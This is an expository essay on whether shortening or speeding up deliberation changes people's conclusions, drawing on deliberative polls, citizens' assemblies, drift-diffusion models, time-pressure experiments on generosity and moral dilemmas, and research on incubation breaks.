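# Does Compressing Deliberation Time Change Its Conclusions?

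## What it means to compress deliberation

Deliberation means weighing reasons and evidence before settling on a judgment, alone or in a group. People often finish with opinions they did not hold at the start. Governments and researchers have held formal events in which ordinary citizens study a public question, argue about it and then give their views. Some last a weekend, others half a year or longer. How much of the change in opinion depends on the length of the process, and how much on what people do during it? If the same people did the same things faster, would they reach the same conclusions?

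Suppose a city asks 100 residents whether it should charge cars for entering the centre, and can pay for 24 hours of discussion. It could hold them over one long weekend, eight hours a day from Friday to Sunday, or over four weekends a month apart, six hours each. Either way, the residents read the same briefing and hear the same experts. But the long weekend gives them two nights to think it over, while the longer schedule gives them about ninety, along with news, family dinners and trips into town between sessions. The two groups might well reach different conclusions, but it would be hard to say why.

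AI makes the question pressing because software can already take over parts of deliberation. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an American event on climate policy in September 2021 in which an automated moderator ran 104 small discussion groups by video. Some proposals go much further and would use AI to quickly reach the judgments that people would otherwise form slowly, which is only worth doing if both processes reach the same conclusions.

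### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Much of the evidence on groups comes from mini-publics, in which citizens chosen by lot, or to mirror the population, deliberate on a public question.

A deliberative poll is a mini-public that usually lasts a weekend. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the format in 1988, and more than 150 have been held since, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* The organisers survey a random sample of the public, invite its members to one place and send them briefing materials with the arguments on each side. Small groups talk with a trained moderator and agree on questions, which they put to panels of experts and politicians. At the end, everyone privately answers the opening questionnaire again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell) describes the first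 such poll, on crime, held in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people, and 301 of them came. The programme took eleven and a quarter hours: 45 minutes of welcome and briefing on Friday, four and a half hours in small groups and three with experts on Saturday, and two hours questioning politicians and a last hour in small groups on Sunday. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later poll, America in One Room, which ran from Thursday to Sunday in groups of about 13.

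A citizens' assembly usually meets over several days or weekends and ends with joint recommendations. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* describes in detail one that six committees of the House of Commons asked how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament wrote to random addresses, and 1,748 people, 5.8% of those invited, said they could come. A computer then selected 110 of them to match the population on seven criteria, including age, region and concern about climate change, and 108 attended in January 2020. The assembly moved from learning to discussion to decisions. Forty-seven speakers addressed the members, some as "informants" who covered the range of views and some as "advocates" who argued for their own. Each table had a professional facilitator, and the organisers changed the seating plan every day. The members decided their recommendations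 by voting on options that they or the organisers had written.

Assemblies tend to be slower than polls, and the people who run them think they should be. For the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė gathered data on close to 300 mini-publics held between 1986 and 2019 and found an average of 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommend at least four full days. Involve, the British charity that ran the climate assembly, sets a minimum of 30 hours, with time for reflection between meetings. *How much time do people need for a public deliberation?* (Redman and Carson, 2020), written for newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs citizens' juries, recommends at least five days over nine weeks. Redman and Carson write that deliberation "cannot be made fast", but also that they know of no research testing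 shorter time frames against longer ones, so their advice rests on what practitioners have seen in their own events.

### What "duration" bundles together

The city's two schedules involve the same time on task, the hours people actually spend reading, thinking or talking about the question. The number of discussion rounds could still differ. Twenty-four hours could be split into four six-hour conversations or sixteen 90-minute ones, and each new round gives people another chance to hear an objection and answer it.

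The schedules differ most in elapsed time, the calendar time from first meeting the question to the final judgment. Part of that time is breaks, and Redman and Carson give several reasons for long ones. Government departments need weeks to answer members' requests for information. Members need time to digest what they have heard. They also need to talk to their neighbours, because otherwise they are guessing what people like them think. If departments answered faster, the first reason would disappear without any loss to the deliberation. Digesting happens in people's heads, and whether it takes an evening or a month is so far an open question. Talking to neighbours brings new people and new arguments into the process, so a longer break adds input as well as time.

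Even in a weekend poll, some deliberation happens outside the scheduled sessions. Luskin and colleagues note that, beyond the eleven hours on the Manchester timetable, many participants began following the news on crime and talking about it with family and friends in the weeks before they arrived, and that discussion carried on in corridors and bars.

Elapsed time also includes sleep and outside events. Sleep may affect what people remember and how firmly they hold an opinion, whatever they do during the day. Outside events affected the climate assembly, which had planned four weekends in Birmingham between January and March 2020 but had held only three when Covid-19 arrived. The organisers moved the fourth online and spread it over three separate weekends. According to Involve's *How we moved Climate Assembly UK online* (2020), members spent about as long on each activity as they would have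 in Birmingham. Spreading the same hours over more weeks would be close to the ideal comparison if nothing else had changed. But the members were now on video calls or the phone, in sessions of about two hours at most, during a national lockdown, and the organisers had added a session on what the pandemic meant for net zero. If opinions changed in those weeks, nobody can tell whether the cause was the longer schedule, the new format or the pandemic.

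### Shortening, speeding up and substitution

Shortening a deliberation means leaving steps out. The climate assembly left some out to fit its agenda. After the introductory sessions, the organisers split the members into three groups, one on travel, one on energy in the home, and one on food, land and shopping, so most members heard the detailed evidence on only one topic. Many assemblies have members write every option themselves, but the organisers had them vote on prepared scenarios, partly to save time. Redman and Carson suggest asking a narrower question when time is short, which they say "saves time at the cost of thoroughness".

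Speeding up deliberation means completing all the same steps in less elapsed time. Moving the city's 24 hours from four weekends to one only speeds up deliberation, provided that the residents still get answers to their information requests before they vote.

Substitution replaces the process with a different one that is meant to reach the same result. For example, Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) note that some people recommend solitary reflection in place of group discussion because public discussion takes so much money and time. A newer substitute is discussion among AI agents. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a test of how long such discussions should run, with 1,900 simulated groups at each of three lengths working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to check a rule. When the experimenters stopped agents from leaving before the tenth turn, the average discussion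 grew from 11.4 steps to 18.1. The rate of "process loss", where a group falls short of what its members could have achieved, fell from 39.1% to 31.9%, but harmful conformity rose from 28.1% to 31.8%. A further extension to 21.8 steps changed little. The substitute therefore has its own duration, counted in turns, and extending it had mixed effects. Because the puzzle has a correct answer and the question of a congestion charge does not, the result doesn't show whether AI agents would agree with the city's residents.

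Each kind of compression needs different evidence. When a process is shortened, one can identify the missing step and examine what it contributed. If a sped-up process reaches a different conclusion, something about the elapsed time must be the cause. A substitute shares so little with the original process that the only adequate test is to compare their results directly.

### What counts as a changed conclusion

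Suppose the city runs both schedules and compares the results. The simplest comparison is whether a majority of each group wants the charge. This matters most for an assembly, which exists to make recommendations. But the majority verdict is a crude measure, since it can flip when two people out of a hundred change their minds, and can stay the same after a large shift in opinion that stops just short of half. The average opinion on a scale of 0 to 10 reflects such shifts, and the change in that average is called the net change.

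The average can hide a great deal. Here is an invented group of eight, where any score above 5 means support for the charge.

| Member | Before | After | Switched sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | no |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | yes |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | no |
| Dev | 7 | 4 | yes |
| Emma | 6 | 6 | no |
| Farid | 4 | 7 | yes |
| Grace | 3 | 9 | yes |
| Hugo | 1 | 1 | no |
| **Average** | **6.0** | **6.0** | |
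| **In favour** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 8** | |

Half the members have switched sides, but the average and the verdict have not changed. The spread of opinion is also the same, because both columns contain the same eight scores, attached to different people.

Han, Fishkin and Luskin argue in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that net change is what counts for democracy, since polls and elections register nothing else. Across 22 deliberative polls, they found statistically significant net change far more often than not. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, are more interested in the reshuffling, which they measure with Kendall's tau. This statistic compares every pair of members to see whether the one who was keener before is still the keener one after. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed, divided by the total number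 of pairs. In the table, 16 pairs keep their order and 12 reverse, so tau is 4/28, or 0.14. A tau of 1 would mean that nobody had changed places, even if the whole group had moved. Both measures are useful for studying compression, because a fast process could match the slow one's average while winning over quite different people. That would be good enough for a pollster, but rather worrying for anyone who thinks the arguments should determine who changes their mind.

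A comparison of two schedules also needs to measure the spread of opinion, because two groups with the same average can be united or bitterly divided. It needs to record people's reasons too. One group might support the charge for cleaner air and the other for the revenue, and they would disagree once most cars were electric. Finally, it needs to measure retention, the share of an opinion change that remains at a later survey, because two schedules could produce identical answers on the last afternoon and different ones a year later.

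None of these measures shows which conclusion is better. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the ideal as "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, but nobody can observe these. They also examine the criticism that group discussion distorts opinion by making members more alike or pushing them towards an extreme. A slow process could do this too, so its result is a point of comparison that may itself be wrong.

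### The experiment that would isolate duration

Most studies of deliberation survey people before and after an event and report the difference. Some of that difference would have appeared without the event, because the news changes and because answering a survey once can affect later answers. To find out how much, researchers give the same questionnaires at about the same times to a control group that takes no part in anything else. Goyal and colleagues show why this matters with data from a 2022 online deliberative poll on rules for virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. On the median question, the variance of opinion fell by 4.0% among those who deliberated and by 6.8% among the controls, who had read no briefing and met nobody, so the fall among deliberators is not evidence that discussion brought people together. The controls also reshuffled heavily,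 with a median tau of 0.296 against 0.248 for the deliberators.

A control group cannot isolate the effect of duration. It shows only what the whole event did compared with no event. Luskin and colleagues call the event "one grand treatment", which covers everything from recruitment to the final questionnaire. All participants follow the same timetable, so there is no variation in length to analyse. Comparing a short event with a long one held elsewhere helps little, because the topic, country and budget usually differ too. The participants may also differ. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, points out that people willing to give up a weekend to deliberate may change their minds more easily than those who stay at home. People willing to give up four weekends could be even more unusual.

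Answering the question requires random assignment to different elapsed times, with content and hours held equal. The city would recruit only residents who could attend either schedule, form them into small groups, and assign each group by lottery to the long weekend or the four weekends. The lottery has to assign whole groups because members influence one another, so the study needs many groups as well as many people. Both arms would get the same briefings, experts, moderators and number of rounds. Esterling and colleagues ran a field experiment with this structure, but varied discussion rather than time. They randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to deliberate on immigration online with others, to deliberate individually, or only to receive information.

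Researchers usually report the result of such a comparison as an effect size, which puts a difference on a common scale. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals typically differ:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

If the weekend groups finished at 6.0 and the three-month groups at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, d would be 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some papers use d for a different calculation. Goyal and colleagues report a d of −1.64 for reshuffling, but they divided the average gap between deliberators and controls by how much that gap varied from one survey question to the next. Their d is large because the gap was consistent, although the median gap in tau was only 0.043. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one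 doesn't show that compression is harmless. The experimenters should say in advance how small a d they would count as agreement, and recruit enough groups to detect anything bigger.

Some problems would remain even then. If both arms started on the same day, they would finish three months apart, with different news in between. The city would therefore have to stagger the long weekends across the three months and survey a control group alongside them. The slower arm would probably lose more people (the climate assembly was down to 103 of its 108 members by the last weekend). Its members would also read and talk about the charge between meetings, which would break the rule that both arms spend equal hours. The experimenters could ask them not to, which would test elapsed time alone, or allow it and have them log the hours, which would test the long schedule as organisers use it.

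## Thinking longer alone, from seconds to minutes

The simplest deliberation to compress is one person thinking about a question alone, with no new information. Experiments also come closest to isolating the effect of duration here, because researchers can randomly assign people to answer an identically worded question either within a few seconds or after a wait. These times are much shorter than a weekend poll, but if a few extra seconds regularly reversed people's conclusions, anyone hoping to compress deliberation would have to worry about every step that involves private thought.

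### How hurrying could reverse an answer

Cognitive scientists often describe a choice between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. A person collects evidence in small, noisy steps and stops as soon as the running balance tips far enough one way. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give as an example the task of judging whether a screen shows more white or more black pixels. With the letters changed, their equation is

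$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW, \qquad x(0) = z$$

Here x is the balance of evidence so far. It drifts at an average rate v towards the answer that the evidence favours, while random noise of size s (the dW term) jolts it up and down. It starts at z, which is zero for someone with an open mind and above or below zero for someone who already leans one way. The person answers "yes" if x reaches the threshold +a first and "no" if it reaches −a first. The chance of a yes is

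$$P(\text{reach } +a) = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(z+a)/s^2}}{1 - e^{-4va/s^2}}$$

Suppose residents' evidence favours the city's congestion charge (v = 0.5, s = 1), but they dislike the idea at first (z = −0.5). A deadline makes people settle for less evidence, which in the model means thresholds closer together. For hurried residents, with a = 1, the top of the fraction is 0.393 and the bottom is 0.865, so 46% say yes and the charge is narrowly rejected. For unhurried residents with the same evidence and a = 2, the figures are 0.777 and 0.982, so 79% say yes.

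The slower group takes 3.3 units of time on average, about four times the faster group's 0.8, according to Srivastava and colleagues' formula for mean decision time. Doubling the thresholds again, to a = 4, raises support to 97% but increases the average time to 8.5 units. The first 2.5 extra units added 33 percentage points of support, while the next 5.2 added only 18.

The reversal depends on the initial lean. If the residents had started at z = 0, 73% of the hurried group and 88% of the unhurried group would have said yes. Hurrying would have made their answers noisier without changing the majority answer.

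The model holds v fixed, so it fits someone weighing evidence they already have, but not a resident who hears a new argument halfway through, because the argument changes v. The drift also may not point toward the better answer. If a person's evidence favors the wrong answer, more time makes them more likely to choose it.

The model also explains why researchers have to control deliberation time to learn its effect, and can't just time people and compare the fast answers with the slow ones. Close calls take longer. With no initial lean and a = 2, a decision takes 3.0 units on average at a drift of 0.5 and 3.9 at a drift of 0.1. Slow answers therefore tend to come from people who found the question hard, whether or not they reasoned more carefully.

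### Sharing money, quickly and slowly

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested the model on generosity. They had 102 people each make 200 choices between two ways of splitting money with a stranger, such as 95 for themselves and 18 for the stranger versus 85 and 21. In some blocks people had two seconds to answer, in others they had to look at the options for ten seconds first, and in the rest they could take as long as they liked. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. The enforced wait made selfish people less selfish. Generous people may have become slightly less generous, but that change could be due to chance (p = 0.167).

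If nobody leans either way at the start, the model predicts the opposite, because hurrying pulls everyone's choices towards 50:50. But the result makes sense if people start out leaning towards the option they usually prefer. When the drift is weak (v = 0.1) and someone starts half a unit towards the answer it favours, they choose that answer 79% of the time with narrow thresholds and 71% with wide ones. Time moderates people here because their initial lean agrees with the evidence, whereas in the congestion example the two conflicted and time moved people towards the answer the evidence favoured. A study that measured only net change could miss this effect completely, since the generous and the selfish moved in opposite directions.

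*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) looked for a shift in people's average choices. Its experiment had about 1,500 participants and was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed the analysis in advance. Each person could take 10 and give a stranger 10, or choose an unequal alternative. One group had seven seconds per choice and answered in 3.9 seconds on average. The other had to wait at least seven seconds and averaged 10.4 seconds.

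| Alternative (self, stranger) | Total paid by the alternative | Chose 10 each when hurried | Chose 10 each when slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 16 | 88% | 89% |
| 16, 4 | 20 | 64% | 65% |
| 12, 4 | 16 | 70% | 77% |
| 10, 18 | 28 | 64% | 56% |
| 11, 19 | 30 | 62% | 52% |
| 8, 16 | 24 | 92% | 86% |

Persson and Tinghög conclude that hurried people care more about equality and less about efficiency, meaning the total paid to both people. The bottom three rows fit that description. But when the alternative was 12 and 4, hurried people chose the equal split less often, which doesn't fit with a greater concern for equality. The evidence on efficiency is more consistent. In every row with a statistically significant difference, the slowed group more often chose the option with the larger total. Adding up two pairs of numbers takes some effort, as Persson and Tinghög point out, and people in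 a hurry may skip it. The shifts are between 6 and 10 percentage points, and none reversed a majority. An exploratory analysis suggested that women accounted for most of the effect.

Time made no difference when the two options had equal totals, such as 10 each versus 16 for oneself and 4 for the stranger. The same participants also judged trades that many people find repugnant, and time made little difference there either. For example, 32% of the hurried group and 29% of the slowed group would allow a legal market in kidneys.

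The best-known claim about time and generosity comes from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who had people play an anonymous game in groups of four and found that they put more money into a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They proposed that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so people cooperate out of habit and only notice on reflection that it costs them money in a one-off game with strangers.

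*Registered Replication Report* (2017) pooled 21 preregistered replications of one of their experiments. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed group, whereas in the original data it had contributed 8.6 points more. The original 2012 analysis could mislead because it excluded people who missed the deadline. In the replications, 65.9% of the hurried group missed it. With such people excluded, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more than the delayed group.

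Suppose, for example, that a third of people are naturally quick and contribute 60% of their money, while the rest are slow and contribute 45%, whatever their instructions. The average is 50%. If researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group only, that group's average rises to 60%. The deadline then seems to have raised contributions by ten percentage points, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

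Some meta-analyses, including one that Chen and Krajbich cite, still found that intuition promotes cooperation. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and traced the overall effect to six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion rather than reason. They detected no effect when they excluded those six. The overall effect therefore seems to have depended more on telling people how to think than on limiting their thinking time.

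### Killing one person to save five

Moral psychologists have mostly studied thinking time with sacrificial dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Approving of the push because it saves more lives is the utilitarian answer, and refusing because killing is wrong is the deontological one. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, the refusal is a quick emotional reaction, and people need slower reasoning to overcome it. If so, more time to think should make people more utilitarian.

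De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, describes a way to test this within the same person. People first answer as fast as they can, against a tight deadline and while memorising a complicated visual pattern, which leaves them little capacity to reflect. They then give a final answer with no time limit. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, ran four studies of this kind. When the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had also been utilitarian in more than 70% of cases.

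The same procedure gave much the same result for choices about money. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) found that people mostly reached both their generous and their selfish choices at the first attempt. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys reviews the evidence and finds "no solid ground" for the assumption, made by many theories, that intuition produces one type of answer and deliberation the other.

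Two-response studies could understate or overstate the effect of thinking longer. Someone who has just given an answer may stick to it to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect. People's moral judgments also change for no apparent reason, so a final answer may differ from the first even if the thinking in between had no effect. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes a study in which people rated the same scenarios in three separate sessions. Almost half said that they had thought about or discussed a scenario between sessions, but only 16.2% said that this had changed their mind. The people who said so and did change a rating accounted for about a sixth of all the shifts.

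Giving different people different amounts of time avoids the first problem, and random inconsistency should affect both groups alike. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, did this with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the slowed group 45.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17, so a large average effect is unlikely.

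The two groups did differ on individual dilemmas. On the footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing the stranger, against 15% of the slowed group, which is the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. In a dilemma about throwing an injured passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat, the difference was smaller and went the other way, with 46% of the hurried group and 51% of the slowed group approving. One weakness is that the 35 seconds had to cover reading as well as answering, so a fast reader might have felt no pressure.

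Smaller studies have found shifts both toward and away from utilitarian answers. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, 65 people answered under a time limit and again without one. Without the limit, their utilitarian answers rose from 48% to 54% in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect and involved no personal force. Removing the limit had no reliable effect in dilemmas where someone had to deliberately use force on the victim. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports that among 119 people, utilitarian answers fell from a narrow majority of 52.9% when they relied on intuition to 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% when they discussed the dilemmas in groups.

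The largest trial found an effect close to zero and the smaller ones had mixed results, so there is little reason to expect more time to make people more utilitarian in general. A meta-analysis by Baron and Gürçay, which Tinghög and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Across 26 experiments that recorded response times, how long people took did not reliably predict which kind of answer they gave.

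### Whether a good argument needs time to work

Besides changing people's answers, time may change what persuades them. People who run deliberations hope that it helps strong arguments win and weak ones lose. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. They chose the story because most readers condemn it at once and resist being argued out of it. They reported that the strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when people had a little extra time to reflect before answering.

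If that were generally true, compression would carry a serious risk even if it kept every argument and every speaker. Cutting a couple of minutes of quiet thought after each argument could remove the advantage that good arguments have over bad ones.

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications that did not reproduce the result. Both used considerably larger samples than the original, made up of Czech students who either answered straight away or had two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument did slightly better, but by the same amount with and without the two minutes.

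The same 2012 paper reported that people became more utilitarian after solving trick questions designed to put them in a reflective mood. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper. In at least one, solving the trick questions first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

The content of people's thinking may matter more than its length. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some people to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, four versions each of 12 stories. The versions differed in whether acting would do more good than harm and in whether a moral rule forbade the action or called for it. Comparing answers across the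 versions separates concern for consequences from respect for moral rules, which the trolley problem can't do because any answer that favors one goes against the other.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules. The time they spent did not explain the difference. In the third experiment, another group paused to think about their intuitions instead and showed no similar increase. The first experiment found practically no difference between reasons and gut feeling on the usual trolley-style measure (d = 0.07), so the many studies that use only that measure could have missed an effect of this kind.

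This is fairly encouraging for speeding up deliberation, at least over such short times. If the instruction to find reasons is what helps, a process could keep it and still save time. The result is less encouraging for a process that keeps the long pauses but gives people nothing in particular to do in them.

### More time for the same thoughts

In *Some Effects of Time and Thought on Attitude Polarization*, Tesser and Conlee (1975) had people think about social issues for different lengths of time and then give their opinions again. The longer people thought, the more extreme their opinions tended to become, in the direction they already leaned. Tesser's explanation is that people call up thoughts that fit their existing view and reinterpret the ones that don't, so their opinion grows stronger without new information.

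The effect seems to have a limit. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011), in *A Self-Validation Perspective on the Mere Thought Effect*, found that opinions became more extreme as people had more time to think. But when people had longer than they needed, they began to lose confidence in the thoughts they were producing, and their opinions became more moderate again.

Polarization of this kind breaks the drift-diffusion model's assumption that evidence arrives independently of what the person already believes. If the residents who start out disliking the congestion charge (z = −0.5) mainly think of reasons to dislike it, v is −0.5 instead of +0.5. In that case, 10% of the hurried group would support the charge, and only 6% of the unhurried group. Extra time produced a majority for the charge in the first example, but here it reduces support. The two cases differ only in where the residents' thoughts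 come from, and a briefing document or a discussion with someone who disagrees is an obvious way to change that.

People also hope that reflection removes influences that everybody agrees should not count, such as the order in which questions appear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on professional philosophers, who should be good at reflection, and on academics from other fields. Participants saw versions of the trolley problem in different orders, and a problem about a disease outbreak that described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Order and wording affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'.

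Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it beforehand. The wait was short, and a longer one might have reduced the effects, though the experts had presumably already thought about these problems for years.

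Order and wording matter a great deal when comparing a fast deliberation with a slow one. If the two present the options in different orders, their results may differ for that reason alone, and more time to reflect can't be relied on to remove the difference.

### Which questions extra minutes change

Extra time helps most reliably when people can check the answer themselves. In a well-known example that De Neys gives, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Someone who stops to add the prices can find the mistake without learning anything new.

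Tinghög and colleagues used a question of this sort to confirm that deadlines affect how people think. People imagined winning money if they drew a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The large bowl held 100 beans, 9% of them coloured, and the small one held 10 beans, 10% of them coloured. The small bowl gives better odds, but the large one has more coloured beans. With seven seconds to answer, 33.8% of people chose the large bowl, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. Time pressure nearly doubled the rate of this mistake, whereas it had barely changed the average response to the dilemmas.

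Even when a question has a right answer, thinking more can make people less likely to reach it. De Neys cites experiments by Beilock and DeCaro with questions such as whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. One rule of thumb is that even numbers usually divide cleanly. On tests where this rule gave the right answer, people who scored lower on cognitive capacity did better than those who scored higher, who tended to work through every step and sometimes made mistakes.

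People generally trust slower thinking anyway. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that both people and language models prefer deliberation to intuition for complex reasoning tasks. This preference is usually sensible for arithmetic, where an extra minute can expose a mistake. In a moral dilemma, two people can both reason carefully and still disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong by redoing a calculation.

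Public questions usually contain some of each. If a city is considering a congestion charge, a few more minutes should help hurried residents work out more accurately whether the revenue would pay for more buses. The extra time may also make residents readier to accept that some drivers lose out if the city as a whole gains, as the slowed group did with the larger totals in Persson and Tinghög's experiment. The experiments give no reason to expect it to shift residents' views in either direction on whether it is fair to charge a night-shift nurse the same as a banker, though those who already have strong feelings about this may end up with stronger ones.

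## Taking a break and sleeping on it

People who get stuck on a hard problem often set it aside and return to it later, which psychologists call incubation. A break adds elapsed time but no working time, so incubation experiments come close, on a small scale, to comparing the city's two schedules. In the usual design, one group works on a problem for, say, 20 minutes without stopping. Another works for ten minutes, does something unrelated for a while, and then works for ten more. If the second group does better, the break must have helped.

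### What could happen during a break

One possibility is that people keep working on the problem during the break. Someone who is supposed to be solving anagrams may keep drifting back to it, which makes the break simply extra time on task. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, describes a way to check. If people secretly divide their attention, they should do worse at the activity that fills the break than people who do only that activity. In experiments where the main task was to think of new uses for everyday objects, people on a break did no worse at the activity, and in one case they did better. Secret work is therefore unlikely during a short, busy break in a laboratory, but it is very likely for a resident who has a month between meetings and drives into the city centre every morning.

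A break may also help people forget a wrong approach. In a puzzle that the psychologist Silveira used in 1971, a man has four chains of three links each and wants to join them into one closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and he can spend only 15. The obvious method is to open one link on each chain, which costs 20 cents. The solution is to open all three links of one chain and use them to connect the other three chains. Someone who keeps thinking about how to join the ends will probably miss this. If this is why breaks help, longer breaks should help more until the wrong approach has faded, and people who aren't stuck should gain nothing. In a variant of this theory, people only need to turn their attention elsewhere, so a few minutes should work as well as an hour.

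People may also come across something useful while they are away. Here a long break has an obvious advantage. Suppose a resident has a 5% chance each day of seeing or hearing something that changes how they think about the congestion charge. The chance of at least one such encounter in n days is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 10% over two days and 99% over ninety. But the wait is only necessary because nobody knows which cue the resident needs. An organiser who did know could provide it on the first morning.

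One explanation is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. If so, a longer break should allow more of this work, provided that the activity during the break doesn't compete for the same mental resources. A break should also help even if it comes before the person has done any conscious thinking. Finally, people may just need rest. *Creativity*, a review of theories of incubation, traces this idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Helmholtz. If it is right, the break should last as long as it takes to recover, and people who aren't tired shouldn't need one.

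These explanations are compatible, and each has some support. The best evidence for forgetting comes from experiments that deliberately mislead people. *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, by Dodds, Ward and Smith, describes several that Smith ran with Blankenship. People had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cake", "blue" and "cottage". Some also saw wrong clues. A five-minute break to read a story helped those who had seen the wrong clues, but not the others.

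Gilhooly describes an experiment by Segal in which people worked on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck and then took a four- or twelve-minute break. The break helped, but it made no difference how long it was or whether people spent it doing a crossword or browsing newspapers. This fits the idea that people only need to take their attention off the puzzle briefly.

Cues can help without a delay. In a 1964 experiment that Dodds and colleagues describe, people who had failed to solve some word puzzles completed simple analogies containing the answers, some before a 24-hour break and others after it. The analogies helped people solve the puzzles, but the break made no difference.

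Gilhooly's main evidence for unconscious work is an experiment in which some people took a break right after hearing the instructions, before starting the task. They later produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people who took a break halfway through, who in turn did better than people with no break. Those who took the early break had no wrong approach to forget, so the result counts against forgetting as the only explanation of why breaks help, at least for tasks that ask for many ideas.

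### How much breaks help, and how long they need to be

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled the experiments available at the time and found that breaks help. According to Gilhooly, it covered 117 studies, and the average effect was d = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who worked straight through. Breaks helped more on tasks that require many ideas than on word puzzles or visual puzzles with a single solution. They helped less when people spent them on demanding activities. On word puzzles, an easy activity helped more than resting, which suggests that reduced tiredness is not the only reason breaks help.

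Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks help more when people have worked on the problem for longer beforehand. Silveira's experiments with the chain puzzle show this. In one of them, people worked on the puzzle for 35 minutes in total. Of those who took a three-and-a-half-hour break after 13 minutes, 81% solved it, compared with 38% of those who worked without a break. When Silveira combined the data with an earlier experiment, people interrupted after only three minutes did no better than people who had no break. For anyone designing a compressed deliberation, this matters more than the average effect, because a break may not help if it comes before people have properly engaged with the question.

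A more recent meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a somewhat larger effect. It combined 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and got an average d of 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). Unlike Sio and Ormerod, Liu and colleagues found that it made little difference how demanding the break activity was. The kind of cue people had received did matter. They say that the effect with misleading cues was "stronger and more negative", but they also interpret it as a sign that breaks free people from rigid thinking. These two statements are difficult to reconcile, so the meta-analysis is weaker support for the forgetting theory than Smith and Blankenship's experiments.

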